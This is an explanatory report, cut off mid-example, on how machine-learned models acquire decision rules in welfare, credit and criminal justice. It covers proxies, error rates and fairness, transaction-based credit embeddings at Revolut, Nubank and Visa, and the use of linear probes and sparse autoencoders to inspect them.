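# Decision rules that models learn for themselves in welfare, credit and justice

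## How a model acquires a decision rule that nobody wrote

Welfare offices, lenders and courts use statistical models to sort people. The model takes in facts about a claimant, borrower or defendant and produces a number, usually an estimate of the chance that the person will do something the organisation wants to prevent, such as making a fraudulent claim, defaulting on a loan or committing another crime. Staff or software then act on the number. In older systems, a person wrote the rule that produced it, assigning a set number of points for a missed payment and another for a recent move. With machine learning, engineers supply examples or a goal, and a training procedure determines which facts count and how heavily, without anyone writing the rule. The resulting rule can predict well and still rely on something the organisation would never have put in writing.

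### A score and a threshold

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defines a decision rule as any function $d(x)$ that returns 0 or 1, where $x$ is everything the file holds about a person. The two values stand for actions, such as granting or refusing a loan, or releasing or detaining a defendant. In practice the function usually combines a scoring function $s(x)$, which estimates the risk, with a threshold $t$, so that $d(x)=1$ exactly when $s(x)\ge t$. A decision criterion is any feature of the case, or combination of features, that changes the score or the decision.

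Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a model of this form. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance before their first payment. The department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25. According to the public record for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's score is the probability that a request is fraudulent. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or declines them without knowing that a model was used to select them. DWP withholds the model's architecture and describes its inputs only as "claim characteristics".

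Training fills in $s$. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the general recipe as a search. Among all the functions $f$ in some class $F$, find the one with the smallest average loss over $n$ training examples $z_i$:

$$\min_{f\in F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)$$

The loss measures how wrong $f$ is on one example. One version of the expression adds a penalty for models that people cannot read, but a builder can leave it out. A feature gets weight if it lowers the loss, whether or not anyone has a reason for using it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), an analysis of how discrimination law applies to such models, gives the example of a police force that ranks applicants. Programmers don't need an opinion on which traits matter. The procedure ignores handedness if left-handed and right-handed officers have performed alike,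 but a degree will probably enter the score if officers with degrees have performed very differently from those without.

The rule a model learns can differ from the rule people had in mind. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to classify them by position. At least three rules fitted the training pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and no test on more pictures of that kind could have shown which one the network had learned.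 The same thing happens outside toy examples. The paper reports that one pneumonia detector had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

High accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which criteria a model uses. Rudin and colleagues add that many problems may have a large set of models with almost the same error rate, and two models in that set can weigh the facts of a case quite differently.

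### What the model learns from

A training example may come with a label, the answer that the model should learn to give. Sometimes that label comes from a person's judgment of the case. Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's welfare models learned from the results of earlier investigations. The British advances model learned from historical claimant data and fraud referrals, according to the National Audit Office in UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. The fairness assessment for DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) explains that when the department checks the model, it counts a flag as correct if an employee then refused the payment. To the extent that past refusals supply the labels, the model learns to predict the reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes the same problem in hiring, where a model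 that learns from who got the job inherits any bias in those choices.

Other labels are recorded outcomes, which are events that somebody logged for another purpose, such as a missed repayment or a conviction. According to the Prison Reform Trust, a charity, the reconviction score that prison and probation staff use in England and Wales predicts proven reoffending within one or two years from fixed facts such as age. The score is part of a wider assessment that staff completed 9,420 times in one week of January 2025, according to figures in Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*.

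A recorded outcome is often more objective than a judgement, but it can fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police arrest black and white Americans at different rates for the same minor offences, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate the risk that a black defendant will offend. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose label for homelessness is the use of homelessness services, so it leaves out people who sleep in their cars or on a friend's couch. The designers chose a twelve-month window so that it would always include a winter, when more people go to shelters.

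Self-supervised learning needs no labels. The procedure hides part of the data, such as the next word of a text or the next payment in an account, and the model predicts it from the rest. Some banks now pretrain models this way on their customers' transaction histories. Rudin and colleagues' formula still applies, with a different loss.

The remaining source is reward. A program tries an action, receives a number, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher numbers. It ends up with a policy, a learned rule that picks an action in each situation.

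Strictly, the claim that a model learned its criteria "without human-designed labels or practice" means that all of its training came from hidden parts of the data and from reward. The claim can also mean, more loosely, that nobody specified the criteria, even if people supplied the labels.

In its strict sense, "nobody wrote" is a very demanding standard. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model set itself programming puzzles and then solved them, while a Python interpreter ran the code and checked the answers. The model received a reward of 1 for a right answer. For proposing a puzzle, it received one minus its own success rate on that puzzle, or nothing if it solved the puzzle every time or never. This steered it towards puzzles at the edge of its ability. No person wrote the puzzles or answers, but the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing,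 and the researchers supplied the interpreter and the reward formula.

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed the human writing too. They started two networks from random numbers, one to write small programs and the other to predict, byte by byte, what the programs print. The program-writing network is rewarded when its output would push the predictor further in the direction it has recently been improving. Neither network trained on any natural data, yet the predictor got steadily better at predicting real text, images and music as the researchers used more computing power. The researchers still shaped the training. They first considered rewarding sequences that are hard to predict, which random noise would satisfy perfectly, and settled on the final reward after trying several versions at small scale. They also tuned the training settings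 against samples of web text and DNA.

Few systems in welfare, credit or justice come close to this. The British advances model, the reconviction score and ordinary credit scores all learn from labels, which for credit scores are past defaults. They belong on the list only in the loose sense. If a bank pretrains a model on transactions and then fits it to past defaults, the model falls somewhere between the loose sense and the strict one.

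### What people still choose

People choose the inputs, the target (or the reward) and the threshold in every one of these cases. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* is right to locate many of the problems in the data and the outcome that people give the training algorithm. It calls that algorithm "the *opposite* of a black box" because the score follows from the data and the outcome. That description is too optimistic for a large neural network, whose owners may know exactly what went into it and still be unable to say what it uses.

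What the model is trained to predict matters most. A police force that ranks applicants by predicted arrests will hire officers who make arrests, and may pass over those who get on well with the neighbourhood. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) describes a widely used healthcare model that predicted spending as a stand-in for need. It predicted spending well for both black and white patients, but black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

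Past decisions can also distort a target. Suppose a child-protection hotline refers a family for help, and the help works. The file then shows no second referral, so a model trained on such files will score similar children as safe, though they need that help. Staff need to know the risk if they do nothing, $\mathbb{E}[Y(0)\mid X]$, where $Y(0)$ is the outcome without intervention and $X$ is the facts on file, but the files record the outcome after whatever staff actually did. One remedy is to train only on cases where nobody intervened. This works if the file includes everything that influenced both the original decision and the outcome, and if some similar families went without help.

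Some analysts now leave this choice to AI. Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for problems of this kind. Without a hint, the models tested in August 2026 never handled the child-welfare or healthcare problem correctly, while newer models tested in September did so in 23% of child-welfare answers and 2% of healthcare answers. When given a plain description of how the decisions affect the outcomes, the newer models answered correctly 448 times out of 450. Human review may not catch the remaining errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour.

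Developers also choose a model's inputs, and leaving one out can make its scores misleading. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to predict reoffending. The version that Corbett-Davies and Goel examined does not use sex as an input. In Broward County, Florida, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a judge who treats women and men with the same score alike will be too harsh on the women.

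The threshold reflects how bad each kind of mistake is. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the worse it is to flag someone wrongly, the higher the threshold should be. Corbett-Davies and Goel derive the exact value from the costs and benefits of each outcome. For pretrial detention, it is the cost of detaining a person divided by the value of preventing a crime. If preventing the crime is worth twice the cost of the detention, the judge should detain at a risk of 50% or more. For a lender, let $g$ be the profit on a loan that the borrower repays and $L$ the loss on a default. At default risk $r$, lending earns $(1-r)g-rL$ on average and refusing earns nothing, so the lender should refuse when $r\ge g/(g+L)$. If $g$ is £100 and $L$ is £900, the threshold is 10%.

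### Two postcodes

Take that lender, with 1,000 past borrowers in postcode A and 1,000 in postcode B. In A 20% defaulted, in B 5%. The cause is unstable work, which is more common in A, but the file does not record it. The lender fits a logistic model with postcode as the only input:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1 A$$

where $p$ is the predicted chance of default and $A$ is 1 in postcode A and 0 in postcode B. The left-hand side is the log-odds. In a group where a share $q$ defaults, the usual loss for such models averages $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. Training therefore sets the prediction for each postcode equal to its observed default rate. The odds are $0.20/0.80=0.25$ in A and $0.05/0.95\approx0.0526$ in B, so

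$$\beta_1=\ln\frac{0.25}{0.0526}\approx1.56$$

An address in A multiplies the odds of default by 4.75. Nobody told the model to hold an address against anyone.

Postcode is a proxy in this model, a stand-in for something the model was not given. Deleting a sensitive column often achieves little because proxies remain. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* notes that race in the United States correlates closely with neighbourhood and high school, so a model with no race column may still use race. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that deliberately exploits this by scoring applicants on postcode alone. It refuses nearly all its black applicants, yet its scores are calibrated, meaning that black and white applicants with the same score default equally often.

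Suppose the lender also records job stability, and 60% of borrowers in A and 10% in B have unstable work. In both places, 32% of borrowers with unstable work default, compared with 2% of those with stable work, so the overall default rates are still 20% in A and 5% in B. When the model is refitted with both inputs, the weight on postcode drops to zero and the weight on unstable work is $\ln(0.4706/0.0204)\approx3.14$. The predicted risk for a borrower in A with stable work falls from 20% to 2%, while the predicted risk for a borrower in B with unstable work rises from 5% to 32%.

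Postcode's weight falls to zero only because work explains the entire difference in this example. If the postcodes also differed in, say, family wealth, postcode would keep some of its weight. The new column can also be a proxy. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes a lender that measures job stability by days worked in the past three years, which counts against women who took maternity leave. Deleting the postcode without adding another column would have been worse than either model, because with no inputs the model gives everybody the average risk of 12.5%, and at a threshold of 10% the lender refuses all 2,000.

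### Counting the mistakes

A yes-or-no rule has four possible outcomes, two right and two wrong, and the common error measures are ratios of their counts. "Positive" means that the model flags the person, and this lender refuses anyone flagged. The table shows the results of both models for the 2,000 borrowers at the 10% threshold.

| Measure | Meaning | Postcode only | Postcode and job stability |
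|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | Flag, and the person would default | 200 | 224 |
| False positives (FP) | Flag, but the person would repay | 800 | 476 |
| False negatives (FN) | No flag, but the person defaults | 50 | 26 |
| True negatives (TN) | No flag, and the person repays | 950 | 1,274 |
| Flag rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 35% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 45.7% | 27.2% |
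| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 10.4% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 32% |

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide when few people default. A lender that approves everybody is right about 87.5% of these borrowers but loses £50,000, while the better model is right about 74.9% and earns £104,000. A real lender could not fill in the table for new applicants, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

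The base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted condition is true, which is 20% in A and 5% in B. It affects the false positive rate, which here is the share of reliable payers who are wrongly refused. The better model gives postcode no weight and applies the same threshold to everyone, but its false positive rate is 51% in A and 7% in B, because more of the reliable payers in A have unstable jobs.

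Reporters at ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk score had a higher false positive rate for black defendants in Broward County and concluded that it was biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that unequal base rates will generally produce such a gap even when every score is accurate. In that county, police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. If the detention threshold were 25%, equalising the false positive rates with the smallest overall loss would mean a threshold of 17% for black defendants and 31% for white ones. The reply is statistically sound, but it depends on rearrest being a fair measure of reoffending, and they themselves treat it as only an approximation.

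DWP publishes comparisons of two of these measures, flag rate and precision, for its advances model, and takes it as a good sign when both are higher for the same group. The model flagged people who are not UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but staff refused flagged requests from both groups at an equivalent rate, and DWP said that it would retrain the model. The better postcode model has no fault but shows the same pattern, flagging 60% of A and 10% of B with a precision of 32% in both. A mismatch between the two measures therefore does not prove a fault, but the comparison cannot rule one out, because staff decisions define what counts as correct.

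The IMA (2026), which monitors the rights of EU citizens in Britain, saw classified details and reported an assurance that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". If this is correct, the extra flags come from other inputs that differ between the two groups. Those inputs may track fraud or act as proxies for nationality, and the people the model flags cannot find out which while DWP keeps the inputs secret.

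## Features learned from unlabelled financial records

A conventional credit score starts from columns that analysts design by hand, such as average spending over six months. Most lenders still work this way, according to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025). Some banks now give a neural network the raw list of transactions instead. The network first trains without information about who defaulted, and learns to turn a customer's history into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers. A small model then learns from past defaults to estimate the risk of default from the embedding. An analyst can say what each hand-made column means, but the numbers in an embedding are unnamed, and nobody chose what they should measure.

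### From transactions to a score

Revolut, a London-based digital bank, has built a family of such networks called PRAGMA. Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) describe each step in *PRAGMA*.

Before a network can process an event such as "€42.10, groceries, Friday evening", software must convert it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list. Each field gives one token for its name and one or more for its value. An amount becomes a token for its percentile band. Common categories, such as the type of merchant, get a token each, and software splits free text into word fragments. The full list has about 60 field names and 28,000 values. The network receives time separately, as the gap to the customer's latest event and as the hour, weekday and day of the month. Revolut's events include payments, taps in the app, trades and messages from the bank, and a short profile adds facts such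 as subscription plan, service region and a band for the account balance.

Training is self-supervised. Revolut hides individual tokens with a probability of 15%, whole events with a probability of 10%, and, for another 10% of field names, every value of that field. For each hidden position the network gives a probability to every token in the list. In its basic form, the masked-prediction loss is

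$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\ln p_\theta\left(x_i\mid x_{\setminus M}\right)$$

where $M$ is the set of hidden positions, $x_i$ is the token that was really there, $x_{\setminus M}$ is everything still visible and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A position costs 0.92 if the network gave the right token a probability of 40%, and 0.11 if it gave it 90%. Revolut softens the target slightly to discourage overconfidence. Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, withholds the next token instead of hiding tokens in the middle, so its network sees only what came earlier and the condition in the formula becomes $x_{<i}$.

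A network trained to predict a customer's payments can learn features useful for credit decisions, even though its loss doesn't include defaults. Suppose a customer's salary arrives on the 28th and their rent leaves on the 1st. Tracking whether the salary came in helps the network predict the payments that follow, so training favours features that track income. It also favours any other feature that makes spending more predictable, which could include the customer's age, religion or country of birth.

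When training ends, the network can turn any customer's history into an embedding $h$. The bank now takes past borrowers, computes $h$ from the events before the date of the credit decision, and attaches a recorded outcome, whether the borrower defaulted. It fits a logistic model for the chance of default $p$,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

with the same loss as in the postcode example. This is the point at which labels first enter. For PRAGMA's credit score, the label is a default within the first 12 months.

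The bank can leave the network frozen, in which case defaults determine only $w$ and $b$. Revolut gets better results from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which also adjusts the network through a small set of extra weights, equal to 2–4% of its size. The features then depend on the defaults as well as the unlabelled data.

### Revolut, Nubank and Visa

Braithwaite and colleagues describe Nubank's model, nuFormer. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name at Visa, the card network.

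| | PRAGMA (Revolut) | nuFormer (Nubank) | TREASURE (Visa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 24 billion events from 26 million customers in 111 countries | About 500 billion tokens of transactions | About 6 billion transactions from 30 million cardholders |
| Network | 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion weights | 24 million or 330 million weights | Three layers, 256 numbers wide |
| Training task | Restore hidden fields and events | Predict the next token | Predict the next transaction and flag abnormal ones |
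| Outcome labels enter | After pretraining | After pretraining | From the start |
| Main test | Default within 12 months | 65 days late on a payment, six months ahead | Abnormal payments |
| Gain over the company's existing model | AUC +12.4%, PR-AUC +130.2% (largest network) | AUC +1.25% | 111% on an in-house measure |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen payer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. PR-AUC averages precision as the threshold falls and the model identifies more defaulters. It is the more demanding measure when defaults are rare.

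Revolut's gain looks ten times larger than Nubank's when AUC is compared with AUC, and a hundred times larger if different measures are mistakenly compared. Much of the tenfold gap may come from the models each company used for comparison. Revolut publishes only relative figures and says little about the model that PRAGMA beat. Since neither AUC nor PR-AUC can exceed 1, the relative gains imply that this model's AUC was at most 0.89 and its PR-AUC at most 0.43. Nubank compared nuFormer with a well-tuned model that used 291 hand-made columns, including credit bureau scores, and 203 million training rows.

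The features PRAGMA learns without labels carry a lot of information about default, but slightly less than features learned from defaults directly. Ostroukhov and colleagues compare several versions of the 100-million-weight network in pairs, and dividing one ratio by another puts them on a common scale. With the pretrained network frozen, PR-AUC is about 64% above the baseline. A network of the same design trained only on defaults, without pretraining, reaches about 75% above it. The best model learns from both unlabelled records and defaults, through pretraining followed by LoRA, and reaches 98%. Ordinary named facts also help, since adding the customer profile to the smallest network raised its PR-AUC by 32%.

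Nubank's nuFormer learns from transaction records but still uses hand-made features. Nubank turns each transaction into about 14 tokens that encode whether money came in or went out, one of 21 amount bands, the month, day and weekday, and the description text. One network reads these tokens, a second handles 291 hand-made columns, and both train together on past defaults. In a smaller test on 10 million rows, the columns alone did better than the transactions alone, with an AUC 0.96% below the combined model's, compared with 2.83% below for the transactions. Nubank could still drop 90% of the hand-made transaction columns that the network had made redundant, with no loss of accuracy.

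nuFormer is also in live use. Nubank runs it every day on all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people, and uses it in credit decisions such as whether to raise a limit. The bank's monitoring caught one flaw that could easily have become a learned criterion. When customers prepaid a buy-now-pay-later purchase, Nubank's systems changed the timestamp on the original transaction, so the records contained a hint about the future. A network trained on them could have scored well in tests by using a clue that would not exist on the day of a real decision.

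TREASURE belongs in this group for its design, but Visa tested it on abnormal payments and on recommending merchants, and not on credit. Nor is it free of labels. Every transaction in its training data carries a flag for abnormal behaviour, and the loss puts that flag first:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{abnormal}}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\min\left(\mathcal{L}_i,\ \mathcal{L}_i\,\frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{abnormal}}}{\hat{\mathcal{L}}_i}\right)$$

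The $K$ other losses cover everything else the network predicts, such as the next merchant, its city and the amount. A hat marks a value that the procedure treats as a fixed number. If one of the other losses is larger than the loss for the flag, the formula shrinks it to the same size. A version trained on the flag alone was 96% better than Visa's deployed system at spotting abnormal payments, and the full model was about 111% better. When Yeh and colleagues used the same data and network but gave every prediction equal weight, the result was 82% worse than the deployed system.

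None of the three papers tests whether an embedding encodes protected traits such as sex, ethnic origin or religion. Visa's paper goes furthest in examining what the features mean. Yeh and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 500 merchants and found that shops from the same country cluster together, with the United States next to Canada. A second plot grouped merchants by type, with drug stores near grocery stores. This is weak evidence that embeddings encode protected traits, because the network had been trained to predict each merchant's country and category, and the plots show merchants rather than cardholders. It still makes the question about cardholders more pressing, since a history full of shops from one country may reveal a good deal about where a customer comes from. Nubank's network takes in the text of payment descriptions, which can name a clinic or a place of worship.

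Ostroukhov and colleagues acknowledge that regulation limits which features a bank may use for certain decisions, but they don't check what PRAGMA's embeddings contain. Braithwaite and colleagues, who all work for Nubank, report on the live system's accuracy, its stability over time and errors in its data. They don't break down scores by sex, age or ethnic origin, and they don't try to name the features. An outsider would need the network and a set of customer records to do either.

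### What the network has to predict

Even when a task uses no labels, somebody chooses what to hide from the model, and that choice can determine which features it learns. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows this with payment fraud at Ant International, a payments company. The network is given the older 60% of a customer's history and must pick out a summary of what the customer did next from a set that also contains other customers' summaries. If those other summaries are chosen at random, the network can often succeed just by matching how busy the account is, since a customer with three payments a month is easy to tell from one with three hundred. Training then does little to make the network detect subtler behaviour, such as a customer switching cards after a refusal.

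Han and colleagues therefore filled the line-up with people of similar activity. They trained both versions on a small number of confirmed fraud cases and had each flag the riskiest 0.5% of payments. The version with the random line-up caught 5.64% of the fraud, while the one with the matched line-up caught 24.62%. As in the star-and-moon problem, the easy version of the task had a shortcut, which became visible only when the model was tested on a different task.

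A lender can also train a model on a task whose answers people can read. Slope, which lends to small businesses, does this because general-purpose embeddings are "opaque to credit policy" (Wu and Huang, 2026, *CADENCE*). Its network takes all the payments between a business and one counterparty, such as a customer or a landlord. For each of the next 200 days, it estimates the probability that the next payment will come that day, and it also estimates the probability that no payment will come. A credit model then uses these forecasts as inputs. On past applications, this let Slope approve 18.2% more applicants at the same loss rate than its older method for finding regular payments did.

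The readable output also exposed a mistake. An earlier version forecast only 90 days ahead, but three calendar months last 89 to 92 days, so training had counted most on-time quarterly payments as payments that never came. In all 46 test cases where a regular quarterly payment arrived on schedule, that version gave "no payment" a higher probability than any single day. An embedding could have contained the same error without any visible sign of it. Even when forecasts are readable, the credit model that uses them has its own rule, and a forecast of steady income can act as a proxy like any other input.

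### Linear probes

A linear probe is the simplest way to find out what an embedding contains. The analyst freezes the network, collects embeddings for people whose trait is known, and fits a logistic model that predicts the trait from the embedding. If the probe predicts the trait accurately for new people, the embedding contains that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Revolut fits such probes routinely, because they take a couple of minutes and show whether a new version of PRAGMA is worth further work. Its probes predict business outcomes such as default, but the same method would work for sex or ethnic origin if the bank held that data for a sample of customers.

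A successful probe does not show that the credit score uses the trait. The lender with two postcodes makes this easy to see. Suppose its network produces an embedding of two numbers, where $h_1$ is 1 for unstable work and $h_2$ is 1 for postcode A. Fitted to past defaults, the credit model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=-3.89+3.14\,h_1+0\,h_2$$

A probe can predict postcode from $h_2$ with perfect accuracy. But changing $h_2$ doesn't change anyone's score, because job stability explains the whole difference in defaults.

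With $h_2$ deleted, a probe can still guess A for everyone with unstable work and B for everyone else, which is correct for 1,500 of the 2,000 borrowers, or 75%. The number it now relies on also drives the credit score. With $h_2$ included, the probe was perfect, but the score ignores the extra postcode signal that $h_2$ adds. The probe's accuracy alone therefore can't show whether the postcode signal it detects affects decisions.

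A failed probe also proves little. If a trait is present only when exactly one of two numbers is high, no weighted sum of them can detect it, though a larger network could.

To learn whether the score depends on a direction in the embedding, an analyst has to change the embedding and see whether the score changes. Let $u$ be a direction of length 1 that a probe has found. Removing it gives $h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$, and the log-odds of default change by $-(w\cdot u)(u\cdot h)$. If $w\cdot u=0$, that direction has no effect on the score. This calculation holds for a frozen network with a linear model on top. In nuFormer the embedding passes through further layers together with the hand-made columns, so the analyst would have to rerun the model on the altered embedding. And when LoRA has adjusted the network, a probe of the original embedding describes features that the live model may no longer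 have. Even when $w\cdot u=0$, the score can depend on a proxy. The job stability example showed that a score can be four times higher on average in A without using postcode.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what the analyst thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the embedding into features, which people then try to name. The split is necessary because a single number inside a network often responds to several unrelated things.

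The autoencoder is a second, smaller network. It takes the internal activity $h$ of the first network, rewrites it as a longer list $z$ in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds $h$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z)$$

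The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second, often the sum of the entries of $z$, penalises having many features active. $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries of $z$. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction in the original network.

Most of this work concerns language models. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, apply the method to tables of personal data and build the result into the prediction itself. One of their datasets, Credit_g, contains 1,000 loan applicants, and the steps run as follows:

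1. Train an ordinary neural network on the labels. For Credit_g, its last hidden layer holds 19 numbers, which are $h$.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild those 19 numbers from 57 sparse features.
3. Freeze both parts and retrain only the final layer $W$, so that it predicts from the rebuilt $\hat h$.
4. Merge the decoder with the final layer. Both are linear, so their product $W'=WW_{\text{dec}}$ gives each sparse feature one weight per outcome, and the prediction depends on the weighted sum $W'z$.
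5. Name the features. For each one, collect the people who activate it most strongly, and have a rule-finding program search for a short description that fits them and nobody else.

XNNTab uses labels from the first step, so its features, unlike PRAGMA's, are not learned from unlabelled data. The rules it finds are easy to read. On Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000, one feature gets the rule "not married, education below level 13, capital gain of at most $8,028". Another gets "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week". Readers can see that these rules use marital status, age and sex, but they can't see whether the transaction models do.

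The scores below are macro F1, which combines precision and recall (the share of true cases found) for each class, then averages the two results. Churn is a dataset of bank customers who may leave.

| Model | Credit_g | Adult | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.716 | 0.815 | 0.750 |
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.799 | 0.747 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.693 | 0.796 | 0.751 |
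| XNNTab | 0.700 | 0.795 | 0.752 |
| Logistic regression | 0.701 | 0.782 | 0.601 |
| Single decision tree | 0.645 | 0.787 | 0.735 |

XNNTab matches the ordinary network, so using sparse features barely reduces performance. But on the credit data, plain logistic regression does just as well, and its weights can be explained without an autoencoder. A simpler model also matches XNNTab's accuracy on Adult. In Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert's *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), XNNTab is right 85.0% of the time on that dataset, compared with 85.1% for a single decision tree and 86.9% for XGBoost. XNNTab compares better on Churn, where its accuracy of 86.1% is level with XGBoost's and well above logistic regression's 80.8%.

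The model is less interpretable than Elhadri and colleagues claim when they call it "fully interpretable". The rule about young women covers only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate its feature, which leaves three quarters of them without a description. Some features have no rule at all but still count towards the prediction. A rule is either true or false of a person, but the model multiplies each feature's weight by how strongly the feature is active. A decision on Credit_g involves 19 active features on average, so an applicant would have to read about 19 partial rules to follow it. Elhadri and colleagues concede that the rules come after the fact and are sometimes missing, and that so many active features make the model harder to interpret.

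### Whether the features recur

A lender could hardly cite a feature from one autoencoder's list as its reason for refusing somebody if a second autoencoder, trained on the same network, produced a different list. Elhadri and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights, so their experiments don't address whether the list would change, but two studies of language models do.

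Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a reference autoencoder on 500 million tokens of activity from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and others on 5, 25 and 50 million. They counted a feature as recovered if it matched the same reference feature on both encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 on each. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) For a version that keeps only the largest entries, the share of features recovered rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. For the ReLU version, it rose from 28% to 41% to 47%.

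The smaller autoencoders reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference, so a good reconstruction is no evidence that the features are the right ones, or the only ones. In one moderately similar pair of features, the automatic description of the first referred to words about cancer and medical research, and that of the second referred to mathematical expressions and code.

Ghosh and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of the random seed. Their runs probably shared one, since two of the three example pairs they print occupy the same position in both lists, which would be very unlikely with different seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues had already tested the seed's effect in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model, and changed only the seed. On average, a feature from one run reappeared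 in about 75% of the others. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

The two results are closer than the figures of 75% and 29% make them look. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every run the same data and compared only the decoder's directions, which is a less demanding test. They also found that unstable features matter less, since deleting four times as many of them as stable features still did less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Unstable features tended to respond to punctuation and fragments of words, while stable ones tended to respond to phrases and broader meanings.

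Taken together, the unstable features cover much the same region of the network's activity in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each run divides that region differently. In the same way, a surveyor can describe any point in a field by steps north and east or by steps north-east and north-west, and both descriptions are equally correct. The autoencoder may therefore have found something real in a lender's records that can be described in several equally good ways. The unstable features' small average effect can also hide a larger effect on the few customers whose records activate them.

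A convincing name doesn't show that the model has learned a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders produced features with plausible descriptions even when trained on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. Their remedy is to train several autoencoders, pool the features and build a new autoencoder from those that recur most often. After some further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activity about as well as an ordinary autoencoder. Nothing in the method restricts it to text, but the papers on PRAGMA, nuFormer and TREASURE report no sparse autoencoders, so it is still unknown how stable a transaction model's features would be.

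## Policies learned from reward

A credit model estimates the risk that a borrower will default, and the lender decides what to do. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, produces a model that chooses the action. Training doesn't require a record of what an official would have done. The model learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is all the information the model has about the situation.

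### How the reward decides what matters

Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. One common family of methods, policy gradients, runs the current policy many times and then adjusts its weights $\theta$:

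$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

$G_t$ is the discounted reward collected from step $t$ onwards, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The larger $G_t$ is after an action, the more the update raises that action's probability. Neither formula refers to the facts that a decision ought to rest on.

In an invented example, each borrower owes a lender £600. The policy determines whether the lender demands payment now, which brings in £300 from any borrower and nothing afterwards, or offers twelve monthly instalments of £50, starting at once. Borrowers with stable work pay all twelve, and those with unstable work stop after three. The table gives the value $Q(s,a)$ of each choice, which is the discounted total the lender receives from taking action $a$ in state $s$.

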